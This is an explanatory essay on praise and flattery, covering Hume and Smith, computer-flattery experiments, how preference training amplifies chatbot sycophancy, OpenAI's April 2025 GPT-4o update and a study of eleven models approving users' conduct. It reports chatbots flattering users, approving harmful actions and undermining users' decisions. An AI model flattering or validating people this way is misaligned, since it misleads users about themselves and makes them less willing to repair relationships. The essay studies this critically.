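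In April 2021 Instagram tested letting users choose whether to hide like counts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said some people had found hidden counts helpful, while others wanted the numbers to see what was popular (Fortune, 2021). The company launched the option the following month, with counts visible by default. Researchers can learn less from this optional version because people who choose to hide counts may already be more anxious about likes than people who don't.

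### A week without Facebook

Leaving a platform seems to affect mood more than hiding like counts does. In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury. According to internal documents quoted in the Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

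This does not show that likes had been making them unhappy. A week away also removes the news, the arguments and the photographs of other people's holidays, and leaves more time for sleep or seeing friends. The participants also knew they had stopped, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

### Hiding who gave the like

On 12 June 2024 X stopped showing who had liked a post, except to its author and the likers themselves, but kept the total visible. A man who agreed with an unpopular politician could now like her posts without his colleagues finding out. If people had been holding back to protect their reputations, posts like hers should have received more likes after the change.

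Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *When “Likers” Go Private*, checked 154,122 posts from 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. X had changed the rule for everybody at once, so there was no random comparison group. Instead, the researchers compared accounts that people might be embarrassed to like in public, such as those of politicians and OnlyFans performers, with safer ones, such as those of singers and gamers:

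effect = (change in likes for risky accounts) − (change in likes for safe accounts)

If likes rose by 10 per cent for the politicians and by 8 per cent for the singers, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. The method assumes that likes for the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which might not hold in an election year. The researchers therefore also compared likes with reposts on the risky accounts, since reposts had stayed public. Neither comparison showed a detectable change.

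In a separate survey of 203 users, people said they were modestly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the average for the group did not change significantly. Chuai and colleagues suggest that people may not act on such intentions, or that many of the likes come from a small set of very active accounts and bots, which have no reputation to protect.

The result is about the people who gave likes, and it does not establish how sincere the likes were. The author could still see who had liked her post, so a follower who wanted to flatter her had as much reason to do so as before.

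### From 60 per cent to 0.19 per cent

The experiments that handed out awards and likes support one part of the comparison with a Skinner box, which is that approval can cause people to do more, even when it is counterfeit. But the effect ranges from 60 per cent on Wikipedia to 0.19 per cent on Facebook, and differences between the studies could explain much of the gap.

None of the Wikipedia editors had received a barnstar before, while Facebook's producers got more of something they already had. A barnstar also appears to mean that another editor noticed a person's work and took the trouble to say so, whereas a like takes half a second to give. If that explains the gap between the two results, a few kind words should affect people more than a large number of extra likes.

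Sample size may also explain some of it. With only 100 people in each group, the true effect of a barnstar could be much smaller than 60 per cent, and small studies are easier to publish when their results are striking. The later Wikipedia experiment again found an effect among highly productive editors, which makes a pure fluke less likely, but it found none among the rest. Independent researchers cannot easily repeat the Facebook and Instagram tests, because only the company can change what its users see.

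None of these tests hid the count from the poster, although that is the change most likely to show whether the number itself is rewarding. Instagram could hide it from a random group of posters for a few months and leave everything else, including comments, unchanged. If likes work like food in a Skinner box, those posters should gradually post less, as a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. The most habitual posters should be the slowest to stop.

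## Praise that the recipient knows to be fake

The Wikipedia editors who won a barnstar by lottery thought someone had chosen them for their work. But a singer who hires a claque knows its members clap because she pays them. If she still enjoys the applause, it isn't because she is mistaken about what they think of her.

David Hume and Adam Smith, writing in eighteenth-century Scotland, discussed people who enjoy praise they know they haven't earned. Both attributed the pleasure to imagination, but Smith thought it could not last under honest reflection.

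### Hume's plagiarist

In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume traces the pleasure of praise to sympathy, by which he means our tendency to take on other people's feelings and opinions. When a woman learns that her neighbour admires her, she at first has only an idea of his admiration. Because the idea is about herself, and she is always vividly aware of herself, it becomes so lively that she feels the admiration too, as pride. She also treats his judgment as evidence, and accepts it readily because she is already inclined to think well of herself.

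On this theory, people should care little for praise they can't believe. Hume says that a soldier hardly values a reputation for eloquence, and that someone who knows he lacks a quality gets little pleasure even if the whole world credits him with it. But he admits that plagiarists are delighted by praise for work they stole. He calls this "castle-building". The plagiarist amuses himself with the fiction that he wrote the book, and his readers' belief makes the fiction feel more solid. The argument runs roughly as follows:

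1. Praise pleases us when we come to share the admirer's opinion of us, if only in imagination.
2. The plagiarist's readers sincerely admire him, so they have an opinion for him to share.
3. He can imagine that he wrote the book, although he knows he didn't.
4. He can therefore enjoy praise that he knows he doesn't deserve.

The second premise doesn't hold for a hired clapper, who may feel no admiration that the singer could share. Hume thinks sympathy reaches its full strength only when we are convinced that the other person really has the feeling. His example is a man in love, who hates to hear anyone condemn his passion but doesn't mind at all if he can tell the speaker is joking. If praise works the same way, a singer should get nothing from applause she knows is insincere.

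Hume also argues that the desire for fame can't be an original instinct, because an instinct would make a fool's good opinion as welcome as a wise man's. That is a good objection to an instinct that values everyone's approval equally, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's Approval Reward, because the reward in his proposed circuit grows with how important the other person seems.

### Smith's two desires

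Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, distinguishes the desire for praise from the desire to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if nobody gives it. One of his examples is a woman who wears make-up and receives compliments on her complexion. He thinks they should embarrass her by reminding her what people would say about her real skin. Someone who praises us for a thing we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person". His argument is shorter than Hume's:

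1. Praise gives lasting satisfaction only if we can take it as evidence that we are praiseworthy.
2. Praise that we know to be groundless is no such evidence.
3. It therefore gives no lasting satisfaction, or "no solid joy", as Smith puts it.

Smith knew that many people still enjoy groundless praise. A liar who entertains the company with invented adventures enjoys their applause because he sees himself through the eyes of the people he has fooled. Hume's account of the plagiarist is very similar. But Smith insists that the liar's pleasure depends on his never examining it, and that only weak and vain people take much delight in praise they know they don't deserve.

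Smith's claim is hard to refute as it stands, because he could call anyone who enjoys fake praise weak. It becomes testable if it means that the pleasure disappears when people consider whether they earned the praise. Hume's view would gain support if people enjoyed undeserved praise from sincere admirers but not from someone they knew was pretending. It would count against both men if people enjoyed praise they knew to be insincere even when they had every chance to reflect on it.

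Smith also thought that undeserved blame hurts even a wise man more than undeserved praise pleases him. Anyone can get rid of credit he hasn't earned by denying it, but people may not believe him when he denies a crime. A singer whom the claque boos is in a similar position, since she may know that they are booing over money but can't easily convince the rest of the audience.

### A computer that praised regardless

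Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested praise from a computer, which couldn't admire anyone. Forty-one people worked with the computer on a cooperative task and received either praise that the researchers called sincere, flattery that participants knew had nothing to do with how well they were doing, or generic comments.

The flattered participants reported better moods than those who got generic comments. They also liked the computer more, enjoyed working with it more, and rated their own performance more highly. The last result is the oddest, because they knew the praise gave them no information about their performance.

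The flattered group responded much like the group that received sincere praise, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference. With about 14 people in each group, the margin of error when comparing two groups is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, so sincere praise might have been considerably more pleasant.

The "sincere" praise in the experiment differed from the other kind in that recipients thought it depended on their work. Neither kind expressed esteem, because a computer of the 1990s had no opinions of people. The experiment therefore suggests that people can enjoy praise they know they would have received anyway, but it can't show how much more they would enjoy a person's admiration.

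*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) still cites this small study for the claim that praise from computers affects people who recognise it as insincere.

#### Old brains

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues that such flattery works because people evolved to respond automatically to social behaviour. During nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially really was a person. On this account, a computer that prints a compliment sets off the same response. People can remind themselves that it is only a machine, just as they can tell themselves during a frightening film that it is only a film, but this takes effort and they soon stop.

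One of their examples is the ventriloquist Shari Lewis, who took her puppet Lamb Chop to a congressional hearing on television violence. After Lewis had the puppet give an opinion, a senator asked her whether she agreed with Lamb Chop. By their account, nobody in the room laughed straight away.

A user flattered by a computer might be responding to its programmer, a person who might wish her well. In their experiments on politeness towards computers, Reeves and Nass asked participants whether they had thought about the programmer, and none said yes. But Reeves and Nass also hold that people are unaware of their social responses to machines, so they can't put much weight on these answers.

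#### When people are too busy to doubt

If liking is automatic and doubt takes effort, a distracted person should still like a flatterer but stop doubting it. Lee (2010) observed this pattern in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* Her participants found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to reject its answers. When she gave them a second task at the same time, the suspicion disappeared.

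This is awkward for Smith. The participants who had no second task could think about the flattery, and they evidently did, since they trusted the computer less, but they still liked it more. He could answer that they were judging the computer's reliability and never considered whether they deserved the compliments. A better test of his view would ask participants whether they deserved the compliments and then measure their mood.

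*Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) describes an earlier experiment by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles in which only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from one another. These users felt better after the flattery and tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth. In an informal survey, most people had expected experienced users to be less likely to treat a computer as a person.

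The finding may be partly luck, because dividing participants into subgroups makes a chance pattern more likely. In their next experiment, on teamwork with computers, Johnson and Gardner found no differences among the 60 students until they separated the experienced from the inexperienced.

### A failed replication

The theory of Reeves and Nass implies that a few decades of living with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, checked this by repeating one of the founding experiments. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".)

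The original 1994 study was about politeness. A computer taught people some facts, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some participants evaluated the computer on that same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same machine gave kinder ratings, averaging 5.6 out of 10 against 4.5, as if they didn't want to criticise the computer to its face. But each group had only ten people.

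Heyselaar tested 132 people and followed the original script closely. Both groups averaged 5.7. Her experiment had a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation, so a small effect could still exist, but she would very likely have detected one as large as the original, which was roughly one and a half standard deviations.

The obvious explanation is that people have got used to computers. Few of the original participants had ever met a machine that behaved socially, and Heyselaar suggests that people respond this way only while a technology is new. She also mentions the possibility that her participants were equally polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share everything through the internet.

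The replication tested politeness, and the flattery effect might have held up better, because a compliment gives people something pleasant to believe about themselves, while they gain nothing by sparing a computer's feelings. Still, Fogg and Nass used the same theory to explain their result, and their sample was almost as small. Until someone repeats their experiment with a few hundred people, the result deserves much less confidence than its fame suggests.

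Researchers disagree about whether the theory applies to newer machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* acknowledges the failed replication but argues that the effect should hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?*, however, reports experiments in which people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people.

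### A flattering leaflet

Flattery from a shop presents a different problem. Real people wrote it, but the customer knows that they want her money.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied this kind of flattery in a 2010 paper. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they worked, in one experiment they gave 55 students a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store and measured both the students' instant reaction to the store and their considered opinion. Three days later they asked the students again what they thought of the store and whether they would buy from it.

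The students' considered opinion (their explicit attitude) took the store's motive into account, but their instant reaction (their implicit attitude) stayed favourable. According to the paper's abstract, printed in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the implicit attitude also had more influence on what followed. In a summary quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, the researchers add that the implicit attitude also did better over time and when the store's reputation came under attack.

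A shopper might therefore dismiss the leaflet's compliment on Monday and still choose the store on Thursday. Perhaps she has forgotten why she discounted the compliment but kept the warm feeling. Hume's man in love doesn't fit this result well, because he recognizes the joke and feels nothing.

The experiment measured what students thought of a store, though, which isn't the same as whether they felt admired. The leaflet may just have put them in a good mood, as a funny advertisement would. The experiment also used 55 students and an invented store, so the three-day figure needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

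#### Flattery without a motive

The shopper distrusts the leaflet because she can guess its writer's motive, but a machine may seem to have none. *Machine talk*, by Chai, Li and Huang, reports five studies of service robots and human staff in shops. Customers were more receptive to flattery from a robot, but they preferred ordinary praise from a human. They thought people flattered them out of selfishness and praised them out of kindness, but they didn't think the robot had either motive.

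So people can welcome a compliment more when they know there is no mind behind it, if the alternative is a compliment from someone trying to sell them something. The customers may have been too trusting, because a shop that installs a flattering robot has the same motive as one that trains its staff to flatter.

Even so, people don't always take a machine's compliments as genuine. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. When a chatbot both complimented them and changed its opinion to match theirs, they became more sceptical and found the conversation less genuine.

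### The same words from a person and from a machine

A researcher can measure how much knowing the source takes away from a kind message by showing everyone the same words and changing only what they believe about the sender. Psychologists have done this with sympathetic replies to people's troubles. Like praise, these replies depend on the recipient's sense that someone cares.

Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People found a reply more supportive and more satisfying when they believed a human had written it. Some would rather wait for a human's reply than take an immediate one from an AI. Similarly, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert (2026) found that AI-written messages created more closeness than human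 ones only when participants thought a human had sent them.

These results favour Hume over Reeves and Nass. The label mattered a good deal, and in Kleinert's experiment it determined whether the AI had any advantage. It would hardly have mattered if the response to kind words were wholly automatic. The experiments are also much larger than the early ones on flattery.

Knowing that the sender is a machine can also help. In six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people who received support from an AI worried less about being judged than people who received it from a human, and that this improved their well-being. A person who might admire you might also think less of you, and a machine can't do either. Someone who feels better after a kind word from a machine may therefore feel better because they aren't being judged, without feeling admired.

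### An audience of bots

In September 2024 the developer Michael Sayman released SocialAI, an iPhone app that looks like Twitter except that the user is the only human on it. When she posts, bots reply within seconds. She can choose the kinds of followers she wants, such as fans, sceptics or trolls.

Devumi's customers bought bots to impress other people, but nobody else sees a SocialAI user's followers, and she can't mistake them for real people. This makes the app a purer case of knowingly fake praise than any singer's claque. If she enjoys the followers' replies, it can't be because they will bring her work or attract real admirers.

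The replies do depend on what she writes, so a post about her dog gets replies about her dog. But if she has asked for fans, she has already chosen favourable replies. The fans' praise reflects that choice, and a worse post would probably have pleased them just as much.

Hume's castle-building may describe the user better than it describes the singer. A child who lines up her toys as an audience doesn't think they admire her, but she still enjoys the game. The bots supply some of the lines, so the user has less to imagine. Smith would presumably ask how the user feels when she puts the phone down.

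The app's existence doesn't answer him, because people might use it to try out an argument on the sceptics, or as a diary that replies, without wanting approval. Sayman was launching a product, so he had no comparison group, and people who found the idea silly could delete the app. Even glowing reviews from the remaining users would therefore be weak evidence that a bot's praise makes people feel better. To measure that, Sayman could have randomly given new users either fans or neutral bots, and asked about their mood on the first day and again after a month.

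### How long the pleasure lasts

The best evidence that flattery can affect people's feelings without convincing them comes from single sessions. Lee's participants liked a computer and distrusted it at the same time, and Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed praise they knew was empty. Chan and Sengupta followed their students for three days. None of these researchers gave the same person fake praise for months, as a vain singer who regularly paid for applause would have received.

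The pleasure may fade with time. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and repeatedly rated their friendship with it. They were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of its likability and of their intimacy fell with each conversation. Children taught by robots also did better than usual at first, then lost the advantage within three weeks. Neither study was about praise, and people tire of most new things. But the chatbot's users presumably knew from the start that they were talking to a program, so experience seems to have changed their feelings, rather than a discovery about what it was.

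Reward learning would explain this if the pleasure of a compliment comes partly from a learned expectation that it reflects real esteem. Suppose a compliment is at first worth 9 to someone, and each empty one moves her estimate a third of the way towards zero. The next is worth 6, the one after that 4, and after ten a compliment is worth almost nothing. If the response is inborn and fixed, as Reeves and Nass believed, it should stay near 9 however many empty compliments she hears. The failed replication and the three weeks with the chatbot both fit the learning explanation better.

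Under the same rule, praise from someone who is sometimes sincere never becomes worthless. If one compliment in three is genuine and she can't tell which, the estimate rises after each genuine one, falls after the others, and averages about 3. This may be why people keep enjoying compliments from a friend they know is too kind.

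## Chatbots that praise their users

Modern chatbots generate their own compliments, unlike the computer in the 1997 experiment, whose compliments were written in advance. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to produce plausible replies. Its developers then train it on people's ratings, so that it produces more of the replies people like. This seems to be one reason chatbots flatter. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant.

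### How ratings turn into flattery

In preference training, people read two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer by how much people would probably like it. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, using the score as its reward. If raters like praise, the chatbot learns to praise users whether or not they have earned it.

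Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight bias among the raters can become a strong one in the chatbot. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.) Reward models commonly assume that people's choices depend only on the gap between two scores:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

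Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his weak poem. One possible answer praises it, another points out its faults, and 60 raters in 100 prefer the praise. To match those choices, the reward model has to score the praise about 0.4 higher. If all praising answers get one score and all critical answers the other, the effect of training is:

odds of praise after training = odds before × (60/40)^β

Here β measures how hard the training pushes the chatbot towards high scores and away from its earlier behaviour. A chatbot that praised such poems 30 per cent of the time before this training praises them 39 per cent of the time at β = 1, 76 per cent at β = 5 and 96 per cent at β = 10. With a hard enough push, the chatbot almost always praises, even though the raters preferred praise only three times in five.

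Real scores vary from answer to answer, which can hide the problem. Suppose critical answers always score 1, while nine in ten praising answers score 0 and the tenth, which is beautifully worded, scores 4. Praise averages only 0.4, so gentle training makes it rarer. Stronger training gives much more weight to the highest scores, and by β = 1 it makes praise more common. A developer who looked only at average scores would expect praise to become rarer.

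With the same 60 to 40 bias, a model that wrongly agrees with a claim only once in a thousand times before training would still do so less than once in a hundred times at β = 5. Training should therefore have less effect on questions the model almost always answers correctly, such as the capital of France, than on whether a poem is any good.

Developers can also use the reward model without retraining the chatbot. They have the chatbot write several answers and show the user the one with the highest score. If 30 per cent of its answers praise the poem, and those answers always score higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of five will praise it 83 per cent of the time. This is true however small the difference in scores, because only the ranking matters.

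Shapira and colleagues say that earlier evidence that preference training increases sycophancy was mostly observational. In their computational experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. The penalty would not remove any sycophancy the model already had. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a user's false belief, but their formula for the effect of training applies to any trait of an answer, including undeserved praise.

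### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which around 500 million people were using each week. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

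OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison criticised this account as "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good report on a system failure (Willison, 2025).

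#### The thumbs-up signal

According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data.

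Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To see how this could happen, suppose a frank answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal and loses by 2 points on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

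Users who press thumbs-up are often rating a reply about themselves or their own work. A poet has a stake in praise of his poem that a paid rater does not. Training a chatbot on users' ratings is like letting the singers at the Opera train the claque by tipping the clappers who pleased them most. No single user decided that ChatGPT should flatter people, and OpenAI says it did not intend this either.

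OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

#### Why testing missed it

OpenAI tested the update on sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

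OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to win, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering.

#### What followed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user ratings look good. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them.

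The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, and many users demanded it back. Some said they missed its warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protest suggests that a company can lose goodwill by making a chatbot less effusive, though these users may have liked GPT-4o's style for reasons other than flattery.

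The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a similar problem at another company. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers had deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities. The article also describes a study of 1.5 million conversations by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In some, the chatbot had undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, yet the users at first rated these conversations favourably, so a developer relying on ratings collected straight after a reply would have counted them as successes.

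### Eleven models and the advice they gave

OpenAI's accounts concern one model that flattered users so much that people complained. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Google's Gemini, ordinarily approve of what a user has done or plans to do. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether models agree with false statements, but a model can contradict a user and still approve of his conduct. For example, if he writes that he thinks he did something wrong, it may reply that he did what was right for him.

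In the main result, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The team used three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for general advice; 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a quarrel; and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. The 49 per cent figure covers only the first two sets, according to Stanford (2026), where most of the team work.

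#### What 49 per cent means

On the advice questions, humans approved in 39 per cent of the replies that took a clear side, and the models approved in an average of 87 per cent. The paper's figure of 48 per cent is the difference in percentage points. It is easy to misread, because the models approved more than twice as often as people.

Most replies didn't take a clear side, however, and the researchers left those out because human judges could not reliably sort the vaguer ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) printed the counts in a preprint with the same title. As shares of all replies to the advice questions, they come to roughly:

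| Who replied | Approved | Disapproved | Neither clearly | Approval among clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

GPT-4o approved somewhat more often than people did, but the larger difference is that it hardly ever disapproved. None of the 11 models openly disapproved in more than about 7 per cent of its replies. Mistral-7B, a small French model, approved slightly less often than humans and still counts as highly sycophantic because it criticised users so rarely. Much of the headline figure therefore reflects a lack of criticism. Users learn little from such a model's approval, as with the teacher's "Excellent".

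The GPT-4o in the table is the November 2024 version, so its high rate predates the notorious April 2025 update. GPT-5 has the same rate, although OpenAI reported a large drop in sycophancy. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI used its own prompts and the Stanford team counted approval of any action, including sensible ones. The team tested the models between March and August 2025, and developers have released many newer ones since.

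#### Harmful actions

When users described potentially harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47 per cent of the models' replies that took a side were approving. The rate ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek. The researchers had no human replies for comparison.

The prompts were single sentences that the researchers took from longer Reddit posts, so the models often lacked the context to judge them. GPT-5 took a clear side in only 8 per cent of its replies. It approved in just over half of those, or about 4 per cent of all its replies to these prompts. The 47 per cent therefore does not mean that chatbots approve of half of all bad behaviour.

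### Strangers on Reddit as the human standard

The human figure also depends on whose replies the researchers chose. Of the 3,027 replies to the advice questions, only 39 came from professional columnists. The rest came from Reddit, where the team generally took the comment with the most votes. About 60 per cent of all the questions came from one forum, r/LifeProTips.

These commenters were advising strangers they would never meet, and some were brutal. One told a user that he was "not just selfish" but deluded, which few people would say to a friend.

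The Reddit comments had also competed for approval and won. Onlookers vote on them and may enjoy seeing someone rebuked, whereas a chatbot's replies are rated by the person it is talking to, who usually prefers not to be rebuked. Some of the difference between the comments and the replies could reflect who rates them.

In a letter to the journal *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the baseline used to judge chatbots sycophantic. He agreed that sycophancy is a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences. But he argued that highly rated comments may not represent real social life, in which humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). A chatbot might therefore seem servile compared with a Reddit commenter but normal compared with a friend.

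*Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. It defends the baseline used in the research as a measure of what people with no stake in a conflict would say, and reports that the result also held with the judgments of paid online workers. It leaves open whether friends' advice would be closer to the chatbots'.

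A chatbot's replies are better compared with a stranger's if the user wants a neutral opinion, and with a friend's if he wants comfort. It is often unclear from his message which he wants, so it would be hard to settle which comparison is right by collecting a better set of human replies.

The posts from r/AmITheAsshole have a different weakness. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster, which set the human approval rate at zero. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. Even an impartial judge would sometimes have disagreed with Reddit, and each disagreement would have counted as sycophancy.

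The strength of a favourable verdict as evidence also depends on how often the models clear people whom Reddit clears, which would need to be measured. Suppose it is 90 per cent. Across the 11 models, the ratio would then be 90 to 51, or about 1.8, so a user who thought he was equally likely to be right or wrong should become only slightly more confident when a chatbot sides with him. The models differed widely, though, with Qwen siding with 79 per cent of the blamed posters and Gemini with 18 per cent, according to The Decoder. On the same assumption, Qwen's support would be almost worthless as evidence (a ratio of 1.1), while Gemini's would be fairly good evidence (a ratio of 5).

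Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions a broader objection from the data editor of the *Financial Times*, who argued that AI models tend to move users towards mainstream opinion and expert judgment. This is compatible with the Stanford results. A chatbot may correct a man's views on vaccines, a subject experts have written a lot about, and still take his side in a dispute with his sister, where it has no expert judgment to draw on.

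### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues next ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, to test how such approval affects people. They published their analysis plans in advance.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit. In each case, Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants read an AI reply that either took their side or criticised them. They wrote a message to the other person, then rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

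In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's conduct either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

In all three experiments, people whose conduct the AI approved of felt more in the right. On a scale of 1 to 7, the difference was 2.04 points in the first experiment, 1.53 in the second and 1.04 in the live conversations. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75 per cent of those the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those it had approved of.

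A possible reason is that the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its replies, according to the 2025 preprint. Someone who spends eight exchanges discussing only his own feelings may think less about his sister's.

#### They liked it and trusted it more

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They were about 13 per cent more willing to use the same AI again, and they trusted both its competence and its morals more. Because participants were assigned approving replies at random, this is direct evidence for the first step in the argument about preference training, that people rate such replies higher. They rated replies separately instead of choosing between pairs, but training a model on either kind of judgment would push it towards approval.

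They also had trouble recognising flattery. In their comments afterwards, 7 per cent of people who had talked to the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those who had talked to the critical one, which was not a significant difference. In the second experiment, approval had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

#### Knowing that it was a machine

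The second experiment also tested whether it matters who people think wrote the replies. All the replies were written by AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the writer more and rated the replies more highly, but the replies changed both groups' views of the quarrel by about the same amount.

This recalls Lee's participants, who liked a computer that flattered them while doubting it. It also qualifies the finding that people find a kind message less supportive when they believe a machine sent it. The label seems to affect how much people value the words more than how much the words influence them. However, the participants knew only that an AI had written the reply, not that it would have taken their side whatever they had done. Telling them so might have had a greater effect.

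The first experiment compared warm, chatty replies with neutral ones. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Approval in a neutral tone influenced people too, so a company could not solve the problem by making its chatbot sound colder.

#### Flattery or criticism?

None of the experiments included people who had received no advice, so the difference between the groups might come from flattery making one group more self-righteous or from criticism making the other more contrite. In the live conversations, participants' average rating of how right they were was about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after approval. If people would have given 5.2 without any conversation, the flattery had no effect and the criticism caused the whole difference. The researchers mention the lack of a neutral group as a limitation, but say that participants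 often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral chatbot might not have solved the problem.

The live experiment also can't show that the approving chatbot led people further from the truth. The researchers chose conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, so a participant who decided he was right may have been right. A chatbot that calls every participant's conduct morally unacceptable gives no more information about who was right than one that always approves. The experiment does show that a chatbot can influence people's opinions of their own quarrels.

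The researchers also measured intentions after a single session, and someone who says he won't apologise may still do so that evening. The effect was smallest in the most realistic setting, where participants knew their own quarrel in detail. Even so, half a point on a seven-point scale is a substantial effect for one short conversation, and many people return to the same chatbot every day.

### Chatbots sold as companions

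Some people talk to a chatbot mainly for company. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI let them create a friend or romantic partner that remembers their day and always responds warmly. Customers pay for this affection, whereas ChatGPT flattered people as a side effect of being trained to be useful.

#### The case for a kind machine

The best argument for these apps is that they make lonely people feel better. Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested this in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, week-long study, the companion continued to reduce loneliness. People also underestimated how much it would help.

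The main explanation seemed to be that the companion made people feel heard. A companion can pay attention to a man's account of his day without praising him, so the result doesn't show that flattery relieves loneliness. But approval may well be part of feeling heard, and the studies of worry about being judged suggest that a man who fears ridicule may talk more freely to a program. Meng warns that attempts to reduce sycophancy in ordinary chatbots could also make them seem less empathetic.

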